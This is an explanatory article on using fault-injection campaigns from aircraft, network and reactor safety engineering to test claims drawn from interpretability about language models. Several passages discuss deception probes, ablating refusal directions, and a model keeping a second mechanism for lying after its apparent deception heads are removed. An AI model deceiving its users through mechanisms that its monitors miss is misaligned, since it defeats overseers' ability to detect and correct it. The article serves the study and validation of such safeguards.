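# Validating interpretability-based safety claims with systematic fault injection

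## What are fault injection and interpretability-based safety claims?

Fault injection is a method of testing in which engineers deliberately break or disturb part of a system and observe what the rest of it does. Engineers began doing this to hardware in the 1970s by shorting connections on circuit boards, and industries that build safety-critical equipment now use it widely. Interpretability is a much younger field, in which researchers study the internal workings of neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, and try to establish which parts do what. Some findings bear on safety, and developers may want to build on them. For example, a researcher might show where in a model the refusal of a dangerous request comes about, or how to tell from the model's internals that it is deceiving its user. An interpretability-based safety claim is a finding like these, offered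 as a reason to think a model is safe.

For decades, safety engineers have tested safeguards by deliberately causing the problems those safeguards are meant to handle. No equivalent practice exists yet for claims about what happens inside a language model.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although the words are near synonyms in everyday speech. They mostly follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

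In some aircraft, a computer moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. The computer stores the desired angle in memory as a string of ones and zeros. Suppose a high-energy particle strikes the memory chip at cruising altitude and flips one bit. The strike is the fault, and the wrong number now in memory is the error. If the computer acts on that number and the nose drops, that is the failure. Often an error doesn't lead to a failure. The program may never need the number again, or may overwrite it a moment later, and the error goes unnoticed. Some faults, which engineers call dormant, lie in a system for years without producing any error until a particular input sets them off.

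Whether something is called a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A failure of the elevator computer is a fault when the system is the whole aircraft.

Something like this example may have happened on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down in cruise without a command from its pilots. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, reports that the event lasted four to five seconds and links it to a probable switchover between flight-control computers. A month later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and operators had to revert to an earlier software version. The cause is still uncertain. The safety engineer Dewi Daniels suspects that the newer software contained a function that the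 other channels did not cross-check, but Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, says this is a guess. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European aviation regulator, calls a computer malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

Such uncertainty is common after failures in service. *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report by engineers at the University of Virginia, gives two reasons: failures can be destructive, and a long time can pass between an error and its visible effect. In an injection experiment, the engineers know the cause because they introduced the fault themselves.

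### Redundancy, and safeguards that seldom act

The main protection against flipped bits in aircraft is redundancy, which means having more parts than the job needs. In the standard arrangement, which Daniels describes, three channels perform the same calculation and a voter passes on the majority answer. If each channel goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, then two or more go wrong together with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about three in a million when *p* is one in a thousand. This formula does not apply if the channels can suffer a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause, such as the same programming mistake in all three, makes them go wrong together.

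Software can also contain redundancy. Daniels helped write the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted. When a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another. Avižienis and colleagues say that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to build a system without any redundancy, and that unplanned redundancy can also stop an error from becoming a failure, just as planned redundancy does. This matters a good deal for neural networks, which nobody designs part by part.

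This kind of masking also hides the loss of redundancy. A voter that keeps outvoting a dead channel still delivers correct output, so the output doesn't show that no spare channel remains. Practical designs therefore usually combine masking with error detection.

A reactor protection system shows the difficulty more clearly. It monitors quantities such as coolant flow, pressure and temperature, and shuts the reactor down if they go out of bounds. Because it rarely has to act, ten years without an incident are poor evidence that it would work. It may contain a latent fault that shows up only when a second fault occurs, and the design may not be able to handle both at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report describes faults as the inputs that a safeguard exists to handle. These inputs rarely occur in ordinary operation, so a tester has to supply them.

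Fault injection can estimate how a system responds once a fault is present, but the same report stresses that it does not estimate how often faults occur. One such estimate is coverage, the probability that the system handles a fault properly given that the fault has occurred. The frequency of faults depends on factors such as heat, ageing and cosmic particles, and engineers have to learn it mainly from records of equipment in the field. A reliability forecast needs both kinds of information.

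### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it generates text by predicting one token after another. For every token in its input it maintains a long list of numbers, a vector, which may have several thousand entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. No layer replaces it. Each layer reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result, so that what travels upward is a running sum. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. In simplified form,

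*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + *a*ₙ + *m*ₙ

where *x*ₙ is the stream on entering layer *n*, *a*ₙ is what that layer's attention heads add, and *m*ₙ is what its neurons add. After the last layer the model converts the final sum into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. When the model processes the word "it", a head may copy information from the noun that "it" stands for. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. A neuron works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers there, applies a simple non-linear function, and writes the result back to the stream. After training, the weights are the same for every input. Most interpretability experiments measure activations, which are the numbers the model computes for a particular input.

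The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons and attention heads seem to respond to several kinds of thing, though researchers still argue over how common this is. Many researchers therefore look for directions instead of neurons that each stand for one idea. A direction is a line through the space of possible activations, and a concept may vary along it even though the line involves thousands of entries at once. If *r* is a vector of length one pointing along the line, the dot product *r* · *x* measures how far the activation *x* lies in that direction. Researchers also look for circuits, which are sets of components that produce a behaviour together.

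A language model differs from engineered hardware, such as a flight computer, in a way that matters greatly for testing. The drawings of a flight computer show three channels and a voter, and the specification gives the purpose of each. A language model acquires its mechanisms in training, and its developers design only the training process. Several components can supply the same information because every component adds to the same stream, and no drawing shows which ones do.

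### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for deception, they collect activations from many honest and deceptive replies, label them, and fit a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *x* + *b* is high when the activations *x* come from a deceptive reply. The probe can then score any new reply. Probes leave the model unchanged, which makes them attractive for monitoring. But Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, not causes. If all the deceptive replies in the training set involved role-play and none of the honest ones did, a probe for role-play would do just as well on that set.

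To learn what a component causes, researchers can ablate it, which means removing or overwriting its contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average value. They then see how the model's behaviour changes. They can also ablate a direction, given by a unit vector *r*, by replacing each activation *x* with *x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*, which removes the part of *x* along *r* and leaves the rest unchanged. However, ablation can put the model into a state that never occurred in training. The model may then stop refusing dangerous requests because it has lost its mechanism for refusal, or because it can no longer understand the requests.

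Activation patching is a gentler method that runs the model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying a component's activation from the Italian prompt into the French one moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment does not show what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A researcher who patches between two dangerous requests will therefore miss any part of the refusal mechanism that responds equally to both.

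Steering adds to the stream instead of removing from it. The experimenter replaces *x* with *x* + *αr*, where *α* sets the strength of the push along the direction *r*. If pushing along some direction makes a model refuse requests for cake recipes, this shows that the direction can cause refusal, but not whether the model uses it without steering.

All four techniques can yield wrong numbers in ways that are hard to notice. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six such breakdowns from work on refusal and moral concepts in four openly available models. When a model already refuses with near certainty, patching has almost no room to raise the figure, and the measured effects switch sign chaotically. A researcher can also measure at a layer after the one where the model settles its answer, and draw a conclusion from what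 is left over. In some designs, which apply the model's rescaling step in a different order, the usual way of crediting individual heads can overstate their contribution to the stream threefold. None of these mistakes produces an error message. Each breakdown appeared in only one or two of the four models, all within a single research programme, so it is unknown how common they are elsewhere.

### Location, monitoring and completeness

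Claims about a model's internals come in three kinds that are easy to confuse. A location claim is that a named part of the model is responsible for a behaviour. A monitoring claim is that the behaviour can be detected from the internals when it happens. A completeness claim is that nothing else in the model is responsible for the behaviour. The examples below are illustrations, although researchers have argued for a single refusal direction.

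| Kind of claim | Refusal | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One direction in the residual stream carries the model's refusal of dangerous requests. | A certain group of attention heads produces the model's lies about its own actions. |
| Monitoring | A probe on a middle layer signals whenever the model is about to refuse. | A probe gives a high score whenever the model asserts something that it internally represents as false. |
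| Completeness | Without that direction, the model has no other means of refusing. | Every lie the model can tell about its actions depends on those heads. |

Different interpretability claims need different kinds of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions to identify which claims each kind of study can support. Observation shows that a component and a behaviour are correlated. Intervention supports claims about how an edit changes some measure of behaviour, typically on average over a particular set of prompts. Researchers largely cannot check what the model would have done with the same prompt under an edit that nobody made, unless they have a controlled source of the right answers.

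A location claim therefore needs an intervention, with controls. Ablating the part should weaken the behaviour far more than ablating a comparable part chosen at random, and it should leave the model's other abilities intact. A persuasive description of what the part seems to represent is weak evidence. Sharkey and colleagues note that people can find plausible meanings for directions picked arbitrarily. They also cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which annotators read very different meanings into the same direction depending on which set of texts the examples came from.

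A monitoring claim can be tested without intervening on the model, since a reading can reliably indicate a behaviour without causing it. The test does require counting misses and false alarms on inputs like those the model will meet in use, which engineers call its operational profile. When the behaviour is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If a model deceives in one reply out of 10,000, and a probe catches 99 per cent of deceptive replies but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for each correct one. On a test set in which half the replies were deceptive, 99 per cent of the same probe's alarms would be correct. To count the misses, testers also need replies that they know to be deceptive by some means other than the probe.

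Completeness is the hardest of the three to support, because it covers everything the experimenter did not touch. The evidence for it is a search of other components and other kinds of input that found no other route, but probably would have if one existed. Even then, the evidence supports completeness only to a degree.

### When a behaviour disappears

Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 dangerous requests. After researchers ablate one direction, it refuses only 3, but it still answers ordinary questions as well as before. Ablating random directions has no effect. This would be a strong result in support of the location claim that, on these requests, refusal depends on that direction.

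It would barely affect the case for the completeness claim. Perhaps all 100 requests were in plain English, and the model has a separate mechanism for requests in cipher, which the test would never have activated. Or the parts of the mechanism may work in series, with some heads detecting danger and writing along the direction, and later neurons reading it and producing the refusal. Ablating the heads, the direction or the neurons would then abolish refusal. Three research groups could each run a sound experiment on a different part and conclude that they had found where refusal happens.

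A fault that leaves the output unchanged is ambiguous too. Cutting one channel of a three-channel flight computer does not change its output, but that does not mean the channel was idle. In language models, a behaviour can partly survive an ablation because other components compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

How much an undiscovered mechanism matters depends on the behaviour. A second mechanism for refusal disproves the claim that the first explanation was complete, but it may well make the model safer. A second mechanism for deception is dangerous, because a developer who removes the attention heads that seem responsible, and sees the model stop lying on every test prompt, may release a model that can still lie through the other mechanism.

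### What would let someone rely on such a claim?

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. By that definition, a developer who drops another safeguard because a deception probe is in place trusts the probe, even if no one has tested it for that purpose. Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability research has commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. The central question is what tests would justify depending on the probe.

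Ablation and fault injection both involve breaking a component and observing the effect. Interpretability researchers use ablation to find out what a component is for, whereas safety engineers already know this and use fault injection to test whether the safeguards cope with the component's loss.

Fault injection has already been used on language models, though so far for other purposes. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) studies how errors spread while a model is running and introduces LLMFI, a tool that can inject a fault at any place in a model and at any moment in its computation. It examines how resilient models are to such errors, not whether anyone has correctly described their mechanisms. *SSCBench* (2026) covers 1,191 runs with injected faults in agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Its main point also applies to claims about a model's internals.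 If a wrong fact spreads through an agent's work, the tester can conclude that the fault propagated. To conclude that the agent relied on the wrong fact despite contrary evidence, the tester must also establish that the evidence was visible before the agent first used the fact, because the injected fault can be identical either way.

To apply fault injection to a claim about refusal or deception, researchers would decide in advance what could make the claim false, deliberately create those conditions, and count how often the evidence behind the claim reveals them. Engineers testing a memory chip can start with known faults such as flipped bits, but there is no agreed list yet of what can make a claim about a language model false.

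## How does a fault-injection campaign test a redundant system?

Before testing a redundant computer, engineers write a fault model, which lists faults that might defeat the computer and states their locations, types, sizes and durations. People can disagree about which faults belong on the list. The engineers then run a campaign, a planned series of experiments that inject these faults to estimate a stated measure such as coverage.

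*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993), from the French public research laboratory LAAS, explains how to plan a campaign and reports a large one in detail. The University of Virginia engineers who tested reactor protection systems for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later adopted its scheme with some changes.

### Faults, activations, readouts and measures

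The scheme is called FARM, after the four sets that define a campaign: faults, activations, readouts and measures. The faults come from the fault model. The activations are the work the system does during the test, such as reading sensor values or handling messages. The readouts are what the testers record, for example error logs, output signals and the times when those signals change. The testers use the readouts to calculate the measures, such as coverage or the average delay before detection.

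Activations need to be chosen as carefully as faults, because many faults would stay dormant in an idle system and the campaign would reveal little about the safeguards. To limit bias, Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both faults and activations at random from those likely to occur in service.

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, six parameters define a single experiment: the inputs to the system, and the fault's type, location, time, duration and value. For example, the inputs might be sensor readings from a simulated reactor that is losing coolant. The fault might be a bit flip in a particular register (a small storage location inside the processor) just after the leak begins. Its duration might be a single instant, and its value is the pattern of bits to flip. Changing any one of these parameters can change the outcome. If the program overwrites the register a millisecond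 after the flip, the fault does no harm, but the same flip two milliseconds later could do harm.

In each experiment, the test equipment restarts the system and lets it run its self-tests, so that no error remains from the previous fault. It then feeds in the inputs, injects the fault, records for a fixed period and saves the logs.

The length of the recording matters because some errors take a long time to show. Let *T* be that length, *n* the number of experiments, and *N*(*T*) the number in which the system detected the error by time *T*. The estimate of detection coverage is then

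*C*(*T*) = *N*(*T*) / *n*

This figure can only rise as *T* grows, so a short recording makes detection look worse than it is. If the testers instead measure whether the service stayed correct, a short recording makes the system look better than it is, because they miss any failure after time *T*. They may need preliminary experiments to choose *T*.

### What can happen to an injected fault

Arlat and colleagues draw what can happen to an injected fault as paths through a graph. The fault may stay dormant, and the experiment is then not significant because the safeguards had nothing to handle. Otherwise the fault becomes active and causes an error. If the system detects the error, it usually also tolerates the error, meaning that the service stays correct, but it can mishandle the error and fail. If the system doesn't detect the error, the service may fail or stay correct anyway.

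The coverage figure depends on how testers count the outcomes. Suppose they inject 1,000 faults, of which 100 stay dormant and 900 cause errors. The system detects 800 of the errors and tolerates 790 of those, and 60 of the 100 undetected errors also do no visible harm. The system has tolerated 850 of 900 errors, a coverage of 94.4 per cent. If the testers also counted the dormant faults as successes, they would get 95 per cent. If they instead left out the dormant faults and counted the 60 undetected errors as failures, because those errors might still be in the system, they would get 87.8 per cent. Arlat and colleagues leave dormant faults out and offer the last method as a more conservative alternative.

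### The Delta-4 campaign

Arlat and colleagues applied the scheme to Delta-4, a fault-tolerant computer architecture from a European research project with industrial partners. The prototype had four nodes on a local network. Each node had a host computer, which ran the applications, and a network attachment controller, which handled the node's messages. In the arrangement they analysed, copies of a task ran on several hosts, and a majority vote decided between their results.

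Two safeguards protected the network. The controller hardware checked itself and was supposed to take its node off the network when it found an error, so that a faulty node would stop sending messages instead of sending wrong ones. The controllers also ran an atomic multicast protocol. It had to ensure that a message to a group of nodes reached all of them or none, that messages arrived in the same order at every node, and that the nodes agreed on which nodes were in the group.

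The campaign tested how these safeguards handled hardware faults in the controller of one node. A tool called MESSALINE forced a zero or a one onto the pins of 86 chips on the controller board, up to three pins at a time. Most of the faults were intermittent, because the team wanted to represent the most likely faults, but some were permanent and others were brief, one-off disturbances. The activations were two types of traffic that the nodes exchanged in various patterns. The readouts showed whether the faulty node had left the network and whether the other three still followed the protocol's rules.

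The team ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or nearly ten weeks of continuous running. Current sensors at the injection points showed that 93 per cent of the faults had become active. The design changed during the campaign, and the table shows the share of activated faults that each of three versions tolerated and the share that drove healthy nodes off the network.

| Version | Tolerated | One healthy node lost | Two lost | Three lost |
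|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, protocol version 2 | 85.02% | 8.73% | 2.80% | 3.45% |
| Original controller, protocol version 2.3 | 90.32% | 7.79% | 1.05% | 0.84% |
| Duplicated controller, protocol version 2.5 | 99.55% | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

Version 2.3 differed from version 2 only in the protocol software, which the experiments had helped the developers debug. Coverage rose from 85 to 90 per cent. The developers then strengthened the controller's self-checks by duplicating its hardware, and coverage rose to 99.55 per cent. The software had also changed again, so the team ran some tests with the new software on the old controller. The results were much the same as for version 2.3, so the gain came mainly from the hardware.

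The final version failed to tolerate 18 of 4,019 activated faults. The percentages imply that 13 of these drove one healthy node off the network and 5 drove off all three.

### Two unexpected outcomes

Some errors never triggered the hardware's detectors, yet the network kept working correctly. Arlat and colleagues point out that a model drawn up in advance might have omitted this possibility. They offer two explanations. The error may still have been in the system when the recording ended, and could have caused a failure later. Or a mechanism the team was not monitoring may have removed it. In practice, it can be hard to tell which happened.

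The loss of healthy nodes was more serious. The architecture relied on a faulty node removing itself without affecting the others. In the first version, about 15 per cent of activated faults also took down at least one healthy node. A single bad chip had become a common cause of failure for several nodes, and a vote among the hosts offers no protection if most of them have left the network.

This finding changed the reliability model as well as the hardware. The team used a Markov model, which lists a system's possible states and the rates at which it moves between them. The states were four, three, or two working nodes, and failure. If faulty nodes had only ever removed themselves, the system could have moved down just one state at a time, with a chance of repair at each step. The team added direct jumps from four working nodes to two or to failure, and took their probabilities from the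 campaign.

In a pessimistic form of the model, losing even one healthy node along with the faulty one brings down the whole system. If repairs are quick compared with the time between faults, this form simplifies to roughly

system failure rate / node failure rate ≈ 4(1 − *h*)(1 − *C*)

The 4 is the number of nodes, *h* is the share of a node's failures that begin in its host, which the team set at 0.9, and *C* is the coverage of faults in the controllers. With *C* at 0.9955, the ratio is 0.0018, so the system should run about 550 times as long as a single node before its first failure. Arlat and colleagues give the factor as 500, or 2,000 if the system can carry on with two nodes. At the first version's coverage of 0.8502, the same pessimistic formula gives a factor of only 17. Raising coverage by less than 15 percentage points therefore made the predicted time to failure more than 30 times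 longer.

The prediction also depends on the model's assumption that majority voting would handle every fault in the hosts. The campaign did not test this assumption, because the team injected faults only into a controller.

### Finding design errors or estimating coverage

The Delta-4 campaign exposed bugs in the safeguards and estimated their coverage, meaning how well they worked. These purposes call for different faults. To estimate coverage, testers need a large sample that resembles the faults likely in service, including the many that the system handles easily. Testers looking for design errors choose awkward cases that the designers may have overlooked, and they need each experiment to be repeatable so that they can check whether a correction works.

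Arlat and colleagues call a mistake in a safeguard a fault-tolerance deficiency fault. Avresky, Arlat and colleagues (1996), in *Fault Injection for Formal Testing of Fault Tolerance*, looked for such mistakes in another Delta-4 protocol, which supported replicated tasks. They wrote its intended behaviour as a set of rules, each stating which events must occur before an action starts and which may follow it. An algorithm expanded the rules into a tree of every possible course of events. The rules were incomplete if none applied at some point in the tree, and inconsistent if more than one did.

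Each path through the tree was then a test. The testers used inputs to bring the real software to a chosen point on the path, then injected a fault there, such as a corrupted message. The software passed if it finished with the result at the end of that path. The tests revealed two deficiencies, although others had already verified the protocol with formal mathematical methods.

That result can't be used to estimate coverage. Avresky and colleagues chose faults to exercise particular paths, so the proportion that the protocol handled doesn't indicate the proportion it would handle in service. A coverage campaign can provide that estimate, but most of its experiments repeat what the testers already know, and it may never trigger a design error that needs a rare combination of events.

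### Twenty thousand faults in two reactor protection systems

The Virginia engineers ran campaigns on two commercial reactor protection systems, which they called Benchmark System I and Benchmark System II because confidentiality agreements prevented them from naming the products. According to the fourth volume of the NRC report, as much as 40 to 50 per cent of the software was code for detecting and handling faults.

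They injected more than 20,000 faults in total. A plant simulator supplied the system with the sensor readings of a reactor in a loss-of-coolant accident. In most experiments, they started the simulated accident, injected a fault into one channel, and checked whether the system still ordered a shutdown.

The second volume of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report covers System I, which received 5,743 faults in its processor registers and about 7,500 in its memory. About 30 per cent of the register faults produced no response, and the system detected all the rest. No memory fault prevented the shutdown. In a separate set of 250 register faults, the system detected 156 and disabled the faulty processor's outputs each time, after 17 milliseconds on average.

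Another 1,600 faults corrupted messages between the channels. In 700 of these experiments, the engineers tried to make the corruption hard to detect. Each message contained its length twice, and the injector altered both copies in the same way while keeping the parity check correct. If the corruption lasted for at least one control cycle of 50 milliseconds, the system should have reported a communication error. The discussion of the results mentions two cases in which it did not, but the table lists four. The engineers ran these experiments without a simulated accident, so it is unknown whether the unreported errors could have interfered with a shutdown.

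System II had three main processors and a voter. According to the third volume of the NRC report, engineers injected 8,883 faults into its shutdown program and operating system, about 370 into registers, and about 1,200 into memory. They found no error that the system failed to handle, so they could give only a lower bound on coverage, which was 0.9995 for faults in the shutdown program.

That bound excludes the 665 faults, out of 8,883, that had no visible effect. In addition, 29 faults left a processor unable to restart until someone removed and reinserted its circuit board. The likely cause was a counter in the system's diagnostics that blocked a restart after too many faults. If so, earlier experiments affected later ones, even though the routine restart was meant to keep them separate.

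The engineers warn against treating any of these figures as a rating of the products, because they tested scaled-down versions to find out whether the method worked.

### What went wrong in the reactor campaigns

These results are weakest for the faults that produced no response, because the engineers did not have time to find out whether those faults were harmless or their effects were just slow to appear. They recommend repeating each of these experiments with a recording five times as long, then with even longer recordings, up to half an hour. Testers should treat any fault that still produces no response as potentially dangerous.

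Of the memory errors that System I detected, it reported 88 per cent within about 1.6 seconds. A smaller group took around ten seconds, probably because they had to wait for a background self-test. Each recording lasted only 12 seconds, so a slightly slower detection would have looked like no response. The engineers admit in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report that they also forgot to record whether the system had disabled its outputs during the long delays. By the time they noticed, the equipment had been dismantled for another organisation to use.

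To reduce the number of dormant faults, the engineers tried to corrupt data just before the program used it. In a simulation, this had raised the share of bit flips that led to a wrong output from 23 to 51 per cent. On System I, however, the injector often delayed the processor long enough to trigger a watchdog timer, which checks that the program is still running, and this spoiled the experiment. The engineers built a much faster injector for System II.

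The engineers also learned not to trust a system's own clock. In one System II experiment, according to the timestamps in the error log, eight seconds passed between the first detection and the switch from three processors to two. The engineers had seen no such delay in the laboratory, so they measured the times with separate equipment and found an average of about 30 milliseconds.

The engineers also injected one fault into each of two channels, 100 milliseconds apart. System II tolerated the second fault every time, but the engineers rejected the results because they had run three of the four channels on the same hardware to save equipment. One fault could therefore affect all three at once. In a real plant those channels would be physically separate.

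The NRC report also includes lessons about planning. The engineers realised only after several thousand experiments that they should have settled the statistical model first. They advise outside testers to set aside a quarter of a project's effort for working with the manufacturer, because the necessary details are often confidential. They recommend starting with the faults the system was designed to tolerate, then testing others, since the system may also be vulnerable to faults its designers never considered. They also advise testers to consult records of past failures and the known ways components fail, and to write down their reasons for choosing the faults.

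### Why a campaign gives no failure rate

The Delta-4 team chose how often to inject faults, so they could predict how long the system would run only relative to one node. It should run at least 500 times as long before failing, which means five million hours if a node fails once in 10,000 hours on average, or half a million if it fails once in 1,000.

For System II, the engineers had to get failure rates from elsewhere. The actual rate was confidential, so they used a representative figure, assuming that each main processor and each output module would fail about twice in 100,000 hours. They combined this with their coverage estimates in a Markov model, in which they counted a failure as safe if the system detected and handled it properly. On these assumptions, the probability of going a year without an unsafe failure was at least 0.999, according to the third volume of the NRC report.

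The engineers then varied the coverage values to see which mattered most. Changing the processors' coverage between 0.9 and 1.0 barely changed the probability of failure, because the output stage could still catch errors the processors missed. The same change in the output stage's coverage altered that probability about a hundredfold. On this model, further testing should concentrate on the output stage rather than the main processors, where the engineers had injected their faults.

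## What does a coverage figure show?

Coverage is a conditional probability, so it does not depend on how often faults occur, but it does depend on which ones do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report expresses this as a sum over every fault *f* in the fault model:

*C* = Σ *y*(*f*) P(*f*)

Here *y*(*f*) is 1 if the system handles *f* and 0 if it does not, and P(*f*) is the probability that a fault, when one occurs, is *f*. The system's design determines *y*, while P depends on the conditions in which the system operates. Injection experiments give information only about *y*, so testers need another source for P.

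### Estimating coverage from a sample

Suppose testers draw *n* faults at random according to P. Their estimate of coverage, *Ĉ*, is the share that the system handles. Another sample would give a slightly different figure, so testers usually add a lower bound. At 95 per cent confidence it is approximately

*Ĉ* − 1.645 √(*Ĉ*(1 − *Ĉ*)/(*n* − 1))

The final version of Delta-4 tolerated all but 18 of 4,019 activated faults, which gives an estimate of 99.55 per cent and a lower bound of 99.38 per cent. The formula for the lower bound replaces the exact binomial distribution with a normal curve, which fits badly when coverage is close to 100 per cent. When there are no misses, the formula gives a lower bound of 100 per cent, even after ten trials.

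A run without misses needs a different calculation. If the true coverage is *C*, the probability that *n* independent trials all succeed is *C*ⁿ. Testers can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, any value of *C* that would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting *C*ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln *C*

To show a coverage of 99.9 per cent, testers need 2,995 trials without a miss. After *n* trials without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/*n*, so 300 such trials rule out a miss rate above 1 per cent, and 30,000 rule out one above 0.01 per cent.

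The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report also gives a rule of thumb that at least 1,000 experiments are needed to show 99.9 per cent coverage. This is a weak standard, because a system with exactly 99.9 per cent coverage has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a miss. Completing 1,000 trials without a miss therefore supports the claim with only 63 per cent confidence.

One miss raises the number of trials needed for 95 per cent confidence from about 3,000 to about 4,700. If the engineers repair the system after the miss, they must restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system. The trials must also be independent. Testers learn little more from 3,000 injections of nearly the same fault than from one.

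### How the choice of faults changes the figure

Suppose that 90 per cent of the faults a system meets in service are flipped bits, of which it handles 99.9 per cent. The other 10 per cent are timing faults, of which it handles 80 per cent. Its true coverage is

0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.979

If testers inject equal numbers of each kind of fault, they will estimate coverage at about 90 per cent. This estimate is wrong, and running more trials will make it more precise without correcting it.

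In this example the error makes the system look worse than it is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report suggests that this is what usually happens when testers give every fault the same weight, because designers put most of their effort into the most common faults. But the report found no study that had checked this, and calls it an open question. The error would go the other way if timing faults made up 90 per cent of the faults in service. True coverage would then be 82 per cent, but the same test would still give about 90.

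The remedy is to estimate coverage separately for each class of fault, then weight the estimates by how common each class is. Anyone who later gets better frequency data can recalculate the total without repeating the experiments.

Testers often choose faults for convenience. Benso and Di Carlo (2011), in *The Art of Fault Injection*, observe that almost every injection tool flips single bits, partly because radiation does this and partly because it is the easiest fault to inject. The tool only has to stop the program, change a bit and let the program continue. A permanent fault is harder to imitate because the tool must keep the program from overwriting it. Benso and Di Carlo also warn against spreading faults evenly over a program's code, because this gives an instruction that runs once the same weight as one that runs constantly.

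### The chance that the fault model is right

Weighting works only for faults on the list. The engineer David Powell introduced the term assumption coverage for the probability that an assumption behind a design or an analysis, such as its fault model, holds in the real system. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, explains that it limits how dependable anyone can show the system to be:

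P(system works) ≥ P(system works, if the assumption holds) × P(assumption holds)

The system may still work when the assumption fails, but the analysis gives no reason to expect this. If the testers in the example above had never thought of timing faults, they would have measured a coverage of 99.9 per cent. But one real fault in ten would have been missing from their list, so they could have guaranteed only 0.999 × 0.9, or 89.9 per cent.

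Powell illustrates the effect with a group of computers that must keep working when some of them fail. If a failed computer always crashes, meaning that it stops and sends nothing more, then two computers are enough to tolerate one failure. If it may instead send wrong messages, and different ones to different neighbours, the group needs four. Powell assumes that each computer fails once in five years on average and that a mission lasts ten hours. His model then gives roughly these numbers of system failures per million missions:

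| Design | Every failure is a crash | 99% of failures are crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | 228 | 228 |
| Two computers, tolerating one crash | 0.05 | 5 |
| Three computers, tolerating two crashes | 0.00001 | 7 |
| Four computers, tolerating one failure of any kind | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If one failure in a hundred is not a crash, the two-computer design becomes about a hundred times less reliable. Adding a third computer reduces reliability further, because it is one more machine that can fail in a way the design cannot handle.

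Engineers can sometimes measure assumption coverage, as in the Delta-4 campaign, which tested whether a faulty controller would go silent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend estimating the probability that the assumption holds and supposing that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. They add that this estimate rests on further assumptions, for example that the engineers built the design correctly. There is no agreed list of faults for the internals of language models, so the assumption coverage of any test of claims about them is unknown.

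### Code coverage and seeded bugs

Programmers use coverage in a different sense. Code coverage is the share of a program that runs at least once during testing, and it doesn't measure whether the program gave the right results. For example, a function might average a list of sensor readings by dividing their sum by their number. One test with two readings runs every line, so code coverage is 100 per cent, but the function will still crash if the list is empty.

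Low code coverage is more informative than high coverage, because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. *Validating Models and Assumptions* points out that a team with a target of 90 per cent coverage implicitly assumes that the remaining 10 per cent of the code can never run, or runs too rarely to matter. For critical software such as avionics, developers may have to justify this assumption for each block of code the tests missed.

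In the 1970s, programmers tried a more direct way to judge their testing, called fault seeding. Someone adds bugs to a program, and the testers look for bugs without knowing which are artificial. Suppose they find 80 of 100 seeded bugs, along with 40 real ones. If they have also found 80 per cent of the real bugs, the program had 50 real bugs, and 10 have not been found.

This estimate depends on the seeded bugs being as easy to find as the real ones. If the testers had found only 40 per cent of the real bugs, the program would have had 100 and 60 would remain, but the number of seeded bugs found would be the same.

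### Mutation testing

Mutation testing automates the process. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the same tests on all of these "mutants". If at least one test fails on a mutant, the tests have "killed" it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

For example, a program may order a shutdown if the pressure or the temperature is too high. In one mutant, the tool changes "or" to "and". A test in which both are too high doesn't kill this mutant, because both versions order a shutdown. To kill it, a test must make only the pressure or only the temperature too high. Some mutants behave the same as the original program, so no test could kill them, and finding them can take a lot of work.

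Mutation testing evaluates a program's tests by making known changes to the program and checking whether the tests detect them. Interpretability researchers use the same idea when they plant a behaviour in a model to see whether their methods find it. Either score is useful only if success with artificial cases predicts success with real ones.

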